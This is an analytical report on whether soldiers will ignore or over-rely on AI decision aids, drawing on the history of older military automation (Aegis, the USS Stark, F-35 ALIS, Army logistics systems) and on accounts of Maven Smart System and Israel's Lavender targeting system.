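# What the disuse of older military automation predicts about reliance on AI decision aids

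## Disuse, over-reliance and the systems being compared

A military decision aid is software that offers a classification, a warning, a target or a plan, which a human may accept or reject. Two older examples are the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, air-defence systems from the 1980s that can sort radar contacts into friendly and hostile. Newer aids use machine learning to pick out vehicles in drone video, search intelligence reports and draft plans, and US commanders relied on them in the 2026 war with Iran. Soldiers often switched off, ignored or worked around the older automation, so that history is an obvious basis for predicting how they will use the new aids. However, early reports about the new aids conflict.

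Some accounts of military AI describe avoidance, and others describe over-reliance. Fortune (2026) reported in June that less than half of the US Defense Department's employees were using AI, at a time when the department described its use as surging. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, reports that special operators in Somalia found Maven's first software useless and disconnected it. The same book describes an officer who later approved Maven's detections in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to reports from Gaza, Israeli officers spent only seconds on each target proposed by a system named Lavender, though Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*,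 consider that account probably wrong.

### Use, disuse and over-reliance

Much of the vocabulary for these behaviours comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 divided how people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance, a plainer word that doesn't suggest bad intent. The operator stops monitoring the machine or lets its output bias a decision. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, as when a crew mutes a missile warning after a week of false alarms and so hears nothing when a real missile comes. Disuse can also take the form of a workaround, as when a supply officer keeps working figures in a private spreadsheet because the official system is slow, even though that system would have given better figures.

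Disuse means passing up automation that would have helped, so a soldier who sensibly ignores a bad tool is not an example of it. In practice, false alarms can make the two hard to tell apart. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and many false alarms to designers who set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a warning system catches 95 percent of hostile contacts and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless ones. If one contact in a thousand is hostile, a thousand contacts will produce about eleven alarms, ten of them false. A crew that learns to ignore the alarm is responding reasonably to its experience, but it risks ignoring the real alarm too.

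In this scheme, designers and managers commit abuse when they automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, without much thought for how well a person can do it. Parasuraman and Riley say abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so one badly planned system may produce both. The scheme reached the US military early, when an Army Research Laboratory report, *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), adopted the terms misuse and disuse to describe how people handle automated aids.

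The terms "over-reliance" and "disuse" describe what people do without explaining why. The usual explanation is trust. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an action that trust guides but does not determine. An operator may trust an aid and still leave it off because there isn't time to engage it. Conversely, an officer may doubt the software but follow it because of orders.

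Automation bias is a narrower psychological cause of over-reliance, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In Iraq in 2003, for example, the operator of a Patriot battery confirmed an engagement against a track that the system had misidentified, a case that *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses at length. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst overlooks a gun crew under some trees because the software drew no box around it.

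Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named the tendency in *Algorithm Aversion*, after five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In one, participants acting as admissions officers predicted how well business students would do, then chose whether their own estimates or the model's would determine their bonus. The model was the better forecaster throughout. But participants who had watched it perform, and therefore seen it err, were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a human who made the same mistake.

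The usual military example is the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 although the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as civilian. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin class this as aversion, since the crew substituted its own judgement for the machine's. In a 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which the crew, under extreme stress, did not seem to recognise what the system was showing. Failing to take in a correct output is different from rejecting it, so the case is a less clear example of aversion than its frequent use suggests.

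Calibrated reliance lies between over-reliance and disuse, and means accepting advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. An analyst with calibrated reliance might accept vehicle detections in open desert, where the software has a good record, and check a second image for every detection in woodland. Lee and See distinguish the calibration of the underlying trust, which is how well it matches what the automation can do, from its resolution, which is how finely it follows changes in that ability. An analyst who trusts the software moderately in both desert and woodland may have about the right level of trust on average but poor resolution.

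Rubber-stamping is approving a recommendation without an independent check, whatever the cause. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a standing procedure, a queue too long for the staff on shift, or a commander's decision that a given error rate is acceptable. Whether an unchecked approval amounts to over-reliance depends on how accurate the software is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### One aircraft, identified two ways

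The older aids were mostly rule-based, meaning that designers wrote the rules that determined the outputs. A machine-learning system bases its outputs on patterns that a program has fitted to data, rather than on rules that someone wrote.

Aegis and Patriot can both identify radar contacts by rule. The software uses a contact's position, speed and response to an Identification Friend or Foe query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer correctly. Patriot also uses the contact's electronic emissions, and Aegis in its automatic mode also uses the contact's course. The software then assigns an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile. A simple rule might label a contact hostile if it gives no valid reply, exceeds a set speed and is heading for the ship. An engineer can read that rule, tell afterwards which conditions were met, and rewrite it. The rule can still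 be wrong. A 1991 Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues in their 2024 brief, warned crews that the identification equipment might be malfunctioning, and a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder would meet the first condition because it could not reply.

To do the same task by machine learning, engineers would collect many thousands of images or radar tracks of known aircraft and label each one. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained model labels each new contact, usually with a score attached. It contains no written rule about speed or transponders that anyone could inspect, and its mistakes can be strange. Manson, in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), recalls that Project Maven's first models, which had been trained on such things as wedding cakes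 and bridal veils, mistook trees for people on the battlefield and once mistook a cloud for a school bus. Engineers could not fix such an error by deleting a faulty rule, because no one had written one. The remedy is to train the model again with more data. Manson adds that such models tend to become less accurate over time.

Older military automation and AI decision aids may look much alike to the operator. In both, a symbol on the screen carries a label, and the operator decides whether to accept it. This similarity makes the older record relevant, however differently the systems produce the label.

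### What the Maven Smart System does

The software company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Maven combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the locations of friendly forces on a single map. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live video or satellite images, and each appears inside a yellow box. A user who selects one can call up a ranked list of the aircraft or launchers that might strike it and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Large language models, added later, answer questions in ordinary English and help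 develop courses of action.

Humans approve at several points in the sequence. Analysts review the labels, and a user picks the target, chooses the weapon and orders the strike. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early version, used in an exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in the summer of 2020. A program scanned satellite pictures and suggested a target, a decommissioned tank. Soldiers studying the same pictures decided the suggestion was right, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The steps after approval now need less human work. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations with the company in May 2026, that once an operator approves a target, the software can connect the sensor to the weapon by itself.

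According to Manson, Central Command says AI generates "points of interest", military language for everything that comes before a decision to target. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, says humans always make the final decision whether to engage, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Both statements would be true whether an analyst studies each image or an officer clicks through a queue.

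People also use Maven for more than targeting. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations, use it to analyse intelligence and operations data, and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgets. The department's AI chief estimates that it has already replaced six to ten other systems. The Army intends it to automate work that soldiers used to do on an older command-post system, according to *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system* (Stenson, 2026).

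### Uptake and reliance

The name Maven covers so many jobs that "the military uses Maven" can mean very little. Uptake is whether people have access to a system and work in it. Reliance is whether they act on its output, with or without checking it. In September 2025 the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a licence that gives every Marine access to Maven, but that doesn't mean every Marine works in it. From July 2026 all Marine units had to report their operations through an application inside Maven, according to C4ISRNET's *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026). That order guarantees that units work in the system, but a unit could obey it daily without ever seeing a suggested target. Even a user count in the tens of thousands, such as CSIS's estimate, would not show how many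 of those people check what they approve.

Crossing use with checking gives four situations, and an account total separates at best the top row of the table from the bottom one.

| | Someone checks the output | Nobody checks the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Used** | Soldiers compare the suggested tank with the satellite picture, then confirm it | An officer clicks "accept" without knowing why the software flagged the target |
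| **Not used** | Operators try the detections, judge them useless and disconnect the software | A Marine with a licence never opens the program |

The case in the bottom left cell is hard to judge. The operators in Somalia had reason to disconnect the software, since by Kraus's account more than half of Maven's detections were wrong even after it became useful. But during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Disconnecting the software may have been sensible given its usual accuracy, but harmful in the case of that detection.

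All four situations can exist in one force at the same time. Fortune's figure covers the whole Defense Department, most of which does no targeting, so it is compatible with an officer approving detections as fast as they appear. By 2018 Maven had spread to more than 60 sites, but Kraus notes that many potential users remained reluctant. One person can also move from one situation to another. GZERO Media (2026) retells Manson's story of an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first, was won over, and ended up clicking "accept" on one potential target after another with little information about why the software had flagged them. His initial scepticism was a poor predictor of how closely he would check later. Lee and See point out that people can trust one function of a system more than another, so the same officer might approve Maven's detections without checking them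 and ignore its suggested plans.

There are three competing views on which of these patterns will prevail. The first is that soldiers will reject machine-learning aids much as they rejected earlier automation. The second is that they will come to approve what the aids recommend with little or no checking. The third is that how much soldiers rely on the aids depends on their force's doctrine and training, not on the software.

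## The view that soldiers will reject AI aids as they rejected older systems

People who expect soldiers to reject AI aids argue that soldiers' circumstances have changed less than their software. Threats are still rare, so most warnings are false. People whose lives depend on a judgement still prefer to make it themselves. Military software still tends to arrive late, run slowly and depend on records entered by hand. On this view, the special operators in Somalia who disconnected Maven's first software behaved as soldiers normally do, and others will mute, bypass or abandon the newer aids for the same reasons. The evidence comes partly from warning and identification systems, where a mistake can kill someone within minutes, and partly from logistics, intelligence and planning software, where the usual harm is wasted time.

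### Why a good alarm is usually wrong

The warning system in the earlier example caught 95 percent of threats and still gave about ten false alarms for every real one. A better detector changes little. If the alarm catches 99 percent of threats, still goes off for 1 percent of harmless contacts, and one contact in a thousand is still a threat, any given alarm has about a 9 percent chance of being right:

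P(threat | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Even if an alarm caught every threat, only 9 percent of its warnings would be correct. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and engineers would have to cut it tenfold, to 0.1 percent, for half the warnings to be correct. The rarity of threats matters just as much. If one contact in ten were hostile, 92 percent of the original alarm's warnings would be correct, so a crew might find the same equipment excellent in a major battle and useless on a quiet patrol.

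Operators learn from the alarms they hear, and the first few can discourage them. If each alarm has a 9 percent chance of being real, independently of the others, about four operators in ten will find that their first ten alarms are all false, and will have interrupted other work ten times for nothing. People respond less, or stop responding, to an alarm that has often been wrong, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Dzindolet and colleagues cite experiments by Bliss and others in which the effect was weaker when people were told how trustworthy the alarm was.

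Whether it is a mistake to ignore such an alarm depends on how the harm of missing a threat compares with the harm of responding needlessly. With about ten false alarms for every real one, responding is worthwhile if a missed threat would do more than ten times the harm of a needless response. A glance at a radar screen takes seconds and a missile can kill dozens of people, so a crew should look every time. But the contact may be an airliner, so a sensible crew would keep the sound on and refuse to shoot on the alarm alone. An outsider could easily mistake that refusal for distrust of the machine. If the alarm sounds hundreds of times in a watch and the operator has other signals to analyse, the glances add up, and looking every time may no longer be worthwhile.

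### Experiments on telling friend from foe

Friendly fire gave the US Army a practical reason to study these reactions. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001) describes two devices that let a gunner send a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target. If the target returns the signal, it is a friend. Such a device can reduce friendly fire only if gunners give its results the right weight.

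To test how people weigh such advice, Dzindolet and colleagues had students look at about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, for three-quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. A program that the experimenters called a contrast detector reported "present" or "absent" for each one. Depending on their group, the students knew it was right 60, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

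In one experiment the students saw the detector's verdict before giving their own. They erred 27 percent of the time when the detector was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and 13 percent of the time when it was right, which they counted as disuse. Over-reliance was therefore the more likely error, and this held at all three levels of accuracy.

In related experiments, the students answered first and saw the detector's verdict afterwards. At the end, they had to choose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Among students who had just learned that the detector had performed far better than they had, 81 percent chose their own answers. Moes and colleagues similarly found that 67 percent of students ignored a detector that had made half as many errors as they had over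 200 trials.

Low expectations of machines do not explain these choices. Students who estimated the errors in advance expected the detector to make about 14 in 200 trials and a human helper about 46. When students in one experiment explained why they had relied on themselves, nearly a quarter wrote that they trusted the detector less than their own judgement. Others gave a moral reason, that a reward ought to depend on their own work. Students paired with a human helper gave this reason more often (44 percent) than those paired with the detector (17 percent), so some of what looks like rejection of a machine is reluctance to depend on anybody.

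The 81 percent figure supports the expectation of rejection, but the students who followed the detector's wrong advice support the expectation of over-reliance. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Advice that comes first can replace a person's own search, whereas later advice is weighed against a judgement already made. The experiments also measured different things, errors on each picture in one case and a single choice about payment in the other, which weakens the comparison. The 27 percent also includes pictures that students would have misjudged without any advice. But if timing does matter, it counts against the rejection view, since Maven draws its yellow boxes before the analyst has formed an opinion.

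The same researchers nevertheless expected disuse to be the bigger problem in war. They argued that people work harder at a task when the result matters more to them than the effort, and that people who work harder rely less on a machine. Because a mistake in combat can be fatal, soldiers should be strongly inclined to do the job themselves. The researchers even suggested that people this motivated might not misuse automation at all, and they cited interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers recalled turning off their automated systems.

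A few interviews are weak support for such a large claim, and the researchers' own theory predicts more reliance on automation when people are tired, bored or doing several tasks at once. An officer on a night shift in a command post may be all three. In an experiment the researchers cite, people over-relied on an automated monitor only when they also had two other tasks to do by hand. High stakes could therefore lead to disuse by a rifleman with one target in view but over-reliance by a targeting cell with hundreds.

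Later research examined whether better information would correct both errors. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three Canadian experiments on a simulated identification aid for infantry. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A contact that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so soldiers need to know the failure rate to judge how cautious to be. Suppose half the contacts are friends, the rest are enemies who never reply, and 20 percent of friendly transponders fail. A silent contact is then a friend one time in six. If 40 percent fail, it is a friend two times in seven.

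Participants in the first Canadian experiment had trouble estimating the aid's reliability. They trusted the aid more when they believed it was reliable, and relied on it more when they trusted it, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance well. When the experimenters told them its true reliability, both trust and reliance became appropriate. To judge this, the experimenters recorded how often each person shot enemies and how often each shot friends. They used these rates to calculate how ready the person was to fire, then compared that readiness with the best policy for that mix of targets and rewards. A participant could therefore disagree with the aid and still be using it well.

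The second experiment varied how the aid switched on and how it presented its answer. These changes affected participants' trust in the aid but generally not their reliance on it, so soldiers' complaints about a device do not reliably predict how they will use it. In the third experiment, participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately. A symbol that faded as reliability fell also helped them tell friend from enemy.

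*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports a trial in which twelve soldiers fired M16A2 rifles with an identification aid that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. The aid's reliability strongly affected how many friendly targets they engaged, but did not significantly affect how many threats they missed. The aid did not slow their shooting to any practical degree. The soldiers evidently used it, but the result cannot show whether they adjusted their trust to its accuracy, because a less accurate aid would lead them into more mistakes even if their reliance on it stayed the same.

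These results suggest that some disuse occurs because users don't know how good an aid is, and that instructors and designers can reduce this disuse, which makes rejection look less inevitable. However, the Canadian experimenters knew the aid's true reliability because they had set it. In the field, reliability depends on batteries, weather, terrain and what the enemy does, so an instructor may have no accurate figure to give.

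### Two warships with idle defences

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the US frigate Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The ship's SLQ-32 receiver could identify the radar of an incoming missile and sound an alarm, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the main operator had switched the sound off. The operator later explained that the alarm went off too easily and distracted from analysing other signals. The base-rate calculation would predict this on a patrol where Iraqi aircraft flew past American ships every day.

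It is much less clear that the sound would have saved the ship. The receiver could still show a warning on its screen, but neither of the two operators saw one. The software's library of missile signatures may have been faulty or out of date, in which case the alarm might not have sounded anyway.

The Stark also carried the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can find and shoot at a missile by itself when set to automatic. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form, found that the gun stayed in standby throughout the attack. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, however, the gun was off until the watch moved it to standby at the last moment. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reports that the captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters the crew normally kept the gun in a manual mode because in automatic it might shoot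 at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. Brindel was worried about what the gun might do without permission, but he may still have believed that it could hit a missile.

The gun also had an intermittent fault, which technicians later traced to a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since March, and its operator had left the control room about twenty minutes before the first missile hit and had not come back.

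Distrust of automation explains even less of the other failures that evening. Another American ship was reporting the Mirage's position by radio every few minutes. Six minutes before the first impact, a radar operator asked to send the pilot a warning, and the officer in charge answered, "No, wait." A lookout saw a missile coming and reported it, but nobody passed the report to that officer. The watch neglected or lost warnings from people as well as from machines. Sharp found that the officer in charge had given little or no credence to the idea that the Iraqi pilot might attack. The case is good evidence that false alarms lead operators to mute equipment, but not that the muting caused the deaths.

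The Israeli corvette Hanit's anti-missile defences were idle on 14 July 2006, when a Hezbollah missile hit the ship off the Lebanese coast and killed four sailors. As far as the public record shows, this was mainly because Israeli commanders did not believe Hezbollah had such a missile. Automatic defences also posed a risk to Israeli aircraft flying overhead. Neither reason implies that the crew doubted the equipment. Sailors who expect no attack may leave even an excellent system off, and a more accurate one would not change their minds until their estimate of the enemy changed.

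### The F-35's logistics system

One of the best-documented cases outside weapons is the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which Lockheed Martin built to manage maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training for the F-35 fighter. ALIS also acts as a decision aid with a simple rule, signaling that the aircraft should not fly if a part's electronic record is missing or wrong. Many parts have these records, which track, among other things, how long the part may stay in service.

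The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, interviewed ALIS users at five American bases for *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020). Maintainers at all five complained that records were often incorrect, corrupt or missing, so ALIS marked aircraft as unfit to fly when maintainers knew the parts were sound. One base had between none and 400 such problems a week over six months of 2019, and squadron leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 bad records. Many of the errors began with the supplier; of 263 spare parts that reached one site in June 2018, 213 came without an electronic record.

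These false alarms were of the same kind as the Stark's and had much the same effect. Users told GAO that squadrons that kept ignoring false alerts might one day ignore a real one. One commander generally made maintainers correct the data before a flight but expected to fly with bad data in wartime. That fits the prediction that people are more willing to override a machine in combat, though the commander's reason was the urgency of the mission, not special confidence in human judgement.

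Staff at all five bases also kept their own records, such as inspection deadlines, partly because they did not always trust the data in ALIS. Users at one base estimated that this took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of two and a half to five full-time people. These records also created risks, since someone copying figures between spreadsheets could overlook a critical item. At another base, the Air Force had twenty people working full-time to follow up ALIS problems and press the contractor for solutions.

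Obeying the system also reduced flying time. In the year to September 2019, unresolved requests for help with ALIS, mostly about part records, grounded aircraft at one base for 9,262 hours, or 9 percent of possible flight hours. Officials at two other bases put the loss from ALIS problems at 2 percent and 0.5 percent, but warned that their figures left out times when commanders had flown anyway. GAO could not say how much ALIS reduced fleet-wide readiness because the Defense Department had never set up a way to measure it.

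The Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Robert Behler, had described similar problems a year earlier. Air Force Times' *Bad data in F-35 logistics system resulting in lost missions* (2019) reports that he found maintainers often had to do by hand what ALIS should have done automatically, and that its data were often incomplete or wrong.

Bad data gave people a reason to distrust ALIS, but they avoided other parts of it for different reasons. Nobody at the five bases used its training-records application as intended, and in January 2018 an Air Force command formally allowed some squadrons to go back to an older system because the new one created too much work. Pilots at four bases found the mission-planning application slow and hard to navigate, and at two of those bases they needed contractors' help to use it. The servers travelled in cases of about 200 pounds each and typically took up an entire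 room on a ship, so squadrons that left them at home did so because of their bulk, not their accuracy. Users at all five bases also said ALIS was generally faster than it had been five years before.

Gizmodo's *AI Has Enshittified America's Advanced Stealth Fighter* treats ALIS as an AI system that maintainers came to distrust, which makes the case seem a closer precedent than it is. GAO described missing part records, contradictory databases and ageing hardware, any of which could cripple software with no AI in it. These faults are a warning for machine-learning aids mainly where those aids will depend on similar records.

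### Analysts, tanker planners and mechanics

Army intelligence analysts had their own unpopular system, the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A). The Army meant it to combine reports, imagery and maps so that analysts could find connections among them. Many users in Afghanistan found it slow, unreliable and hard to learn. In 2010 Major General Michael Flynn, then the senior US military intelligence officer there, sent the Pentagon an urgent request for a better analytical tool. Several units asked for Palantir's software by name. In 2012 the Pentagon's testing office judged DCGS-A neither effective nor suitable for operations. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for planning to develop a new version without properly considering commercial products, and won. In 2019 the Army chose Palantir to supply part of the replacement.

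The analysts' requests weaken the case that soldiers will reject Maven. The analysts objected to one piece of analytical software and asked for another, made by the company that now builds the Maven Smart System.

When members of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, visited the American air operations centre in Qatar in 2016, they were surprised to find staff planning aerial refuelling on a whiteboard. The planners had to match tankers with the fighters and bombers that needed fuel, at the right time, altitude and place, and one change could upset the rest of the plan. The centre's official planning software did not handle this matching well, so the planners worked out the answer on the board and then typed it in. A small team of Air Force and commercial programmers built a replacement called Jigsaw within months, and the planners adopted it. The Air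 Force credited Jigsaw with saving fuel, because planners could cover the same missions with fewer tankers.

The planners' use of a whiteboard hardly counts as disuse of automation, since they had no adequate program to reject. The whiteboard made up for a missing function, so they quickly stopped using it once someone supplied that function.

Army mechanics have avoided a system while still nominally using it. Regulations required them to record their working hours in the Global Combat Support System–Army, and commanders judged from the totals how well they were using their staff. *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026) found that in a typical month more than half the entries were 0.1 or 0.2 hours (six or twelve minutes). Most entries for hands-on repairs were under an hour, even for jobs that should take several hours according to the equipment's manual. Some of the short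 entries must be true, but nobody can tell which. A few very large entries offset the tiny ones, so commanders' totals can look normal.

Callahan and colleagues, all Army captains who work as data scientists or analysts, attribute the pattern to incentives. An accurate entry takes effort and brings the mechanic no benefit, while a missing entry can bring trouble from superiors, so entering a token number is the easiest way to meet the requirement. The problem extends beyond records of working hours. The captains also examined 196,516 observations from 4,097 Army bulldozers and judged more than 82 percent of them useless. About 62 percent of the machines had obvious errors in their records, such as odometer readings that ran backwards.

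*Show Me the Data!* (Reed, 2026) reports that in November 2025, 10,627 of 14,123 maintenance personnel, or 75 percent, failed to enter timesheets that accounted for a full 40-hour week. Reed, an Army maintenance officer, regards this as a failure of leadership and professional ethics, and wants a change of culture. The incentive explanation is more convincing, because soldiers with the same professional code keep better records when the records are useful to them. In a revised regulation of April 2026, the Army removed the requirement to track how fully units employ their mechanics.

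The timesheet contained no advice for the mechanics to refuse, and a count of log-ins would even show good uptake. Their case bears on AI aids indirectly. A model trained on those entries would predict that half of all repairs take twelve minutes or less, and mechanics who knew how the entries were made would be right to doubt its forecasts.

### Why people left the systems idle

Five causes account for most of these cases. Some involve doubt about the software's output, and others only the trouble of using it.

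| Cause | Example | What people did | Did they doubt the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | The Stark's missile warning; ALIS alerts to ground sound aircraft | Muted the sound; flew anyway | Yes |
| Bad data | Missing part records in ALIS | Kept their own spreadsheets | Yes |
| Double entry | Refuelling plans worked out on a whiteboard, then typed in | Planned on the board and treated the software as paperwork | No |
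| Slowness | DCGS-A; some ALIS applications | Asked for another product; worked extra hours | Not necessarily |
| Poor fit to the task | ALIS training records; Army timesheets | Went back to an older system; entered token numbers | No |

More accurate software solves the problem only where users doubted the output, not where they found the system too much trouble to use. If every output had been correct, the Stark's operator would have had no reason to mute the alarm, and the F-35 maintainers could have thrown away many of their spreadsheets. But the tanker planners would still have used their whiteboard, and the mechanics would still have typed 0.1.

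The idle guns and missiles of the Stark and the Hanit fit the table poorly because their crews were deciding how far to let a weapon act on its own, based on what they expected from the enemy and whom they might hit by mistake. The crews of Patriot batteries and Aegis ships have faced the same decision, and their commanders' rules have strongly influenced it.

### How well the record supports the prediction

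Soldiers' disuse of older systems owes at least as much to friction, meaning the time and trouble of using a tool, as to distrust. This weakens the case for expecting them to reject AI aids too. If soldiers avoided DCGS-A because it was slow, they have no such reason to avoid a fast program. We also can't infer from their impatience with slow software how carefully they would check a fast program. A designer who cuts a task to a single click removes a cause of disuse, but may also remove the point at which someone would have checked again.

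The people in these cases also had another way to do the job. An F-35 maintainer could inspect the part, the tanker planners had their board, and squadrons could return to an older training system. Without such an alternative, soldiers may complain about a tool but still use it. Despite their complaints, users at all five F-35 bases had completed deployments with ALIS. An analyst who must search thousands of satellite images before morning may have no practical substitute for the software, and someone viewing a distant building on a screen cannot go there to check.

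The cases we know about also come mostly from investigations of failures. The Navy investigated the Stark because 37 people had died, and Congress asked GAO to look at ALIS because it was in trouble. No one holds an inquiry into an alarm that sounded when it should have, or audits a scheduling program that planners use every morning without complaint. The record therefore shows that disuse happens, and often why, but it cannot show how common disuse is among all the systems that armed forces have bought, so it does not support the conclusion that soldiers usually reject automation.

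Several of the rejected tools also had popular successors, including Palantir's software and Jigsaw. Callahan and colleagues describe another. Army aviation units used to track their mechanics' training on paper, which someone updated once a week at best. The experimental Aviation Maintenance Analytics Platform let mechanics log a task as they finished it, filled in repeated information for them and showed them their own progress. Units across Army aviation have adopted it, and its records have been clean enough to build a predictive model on. Callahan and colleagues advocate this kind of design and give no figures for how many units use the program. Even so, its adoption is hard to reconcile with a general military dislike of automation.

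Armed forces have also begun to buy software differently. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes how the Army is replacing its battlefield command networks with largely commercial equipment and new software. The Army tries these out with whole divisions and changes them in response to what soldiers report. After one series of tests, it recommended, among other changes, tougher, waterproof kits for use in mud and forest. If much of the older disuse occurred because systems fit the task poorly, this process should prevent some disuse of the new ones. Consulting soldiers does not guarantee that result, however, and GAO also found that the Army had neither a detailed schedule for equipping its units nor a full estimate of the cost.

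These objections weaken the base-rate argument less than the rest of the case, because that argument depends only on how rare the target is and how often the software mistakes harmless things for targets. A program that searches a whole country's imagery for a few missile launchers has the same base-rate problem as an alarm on a frigate. The argument predicts that people will stop using such a program, but by Kraus's account they had begun to find Maven useful when more than half of its detections were still wrong, and they kept using it. This may be because its false alarms were less disruptive. The Stark's operator had to break off other work whenever the missile warning sounded, whereas an analyst already studying an image can dismiss a wrong yellow box with a glance.

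## The view that soldiers will approve what AI recommends

An analyst can accept a wrong yellow box as quickly as dismiss it, and people who expect over-reliance think analysts will make a habit of accepting. Crews learn to ignore a missile warning that is usually false, but a reviewer whose software is right nine times in ten learns to agree with it, because approving everything is also right nine times in ten and takes no effort. The reviewer may also have a long queue, superiors asking for results and no other way to search the data, and may not hear what happened after each approval. Under those conditions, the reviewer would have little reason to look harder during an ordinary shift.

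The main evidence for this view comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. Abraham (2024) reported in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972, that the Israeli army had used an AI system with little human oversight to mark tens of thousands of Gazans for assassination. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with such systems.

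Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) suggests buildings and other structures to attack. "Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already marked and alerts an officer when one of them reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch examined these tools in September 2024 and confirmed that the military uses a phone-tracking tool of this kind, but could not confirm its other technical details.

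### From a score to a strike

Lavender's designers began with people whom the military already regarded as militants. The software finds characteristics that recur in their surveillance records, then looks for them among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. According to Abraham's sources, it gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Human Rights Watch thinks the method is probably positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain some confirmed examples and many more people whose status is unknown. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the Israeli signals-intelligence unit 8200, described a similar system in a 2021 book, in which a person's rating might rise for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or for often changing phones or addresses, both of which many civilians do in a war.

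The choice of training examples also affects whom a model selects. One source who had worked with the data scientists who trained Lavender said the training examples included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A model trained on such people will tend to select other civilians who resemble them.

Officers set the threshold a person's rating must pass for that person to become a potential target. The number of potential targets peaked at about 37,000. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the total changed constantly with the threshold, and that a looser definition of a Hamas operative brought in police and civil defence workers. Lowering the threshold lengthens the list and usually raises the error rate. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90, of whom 5 percent are not militants, and another 10,000 score between 80 and 90, of whom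 25 percent are not. Moving the threshold from 90 to 80 would double the list and triple the error rate, to 15 percent.

Early in the war, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks in, the sources said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without asking why the system had chosen each person or looking at the raw intelligence.

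For suspected junior militants, the remaining human review was mainly a check that the target was a man, because the army believed the armed groups had no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and reviewed dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check might reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a phone had passed to another man.

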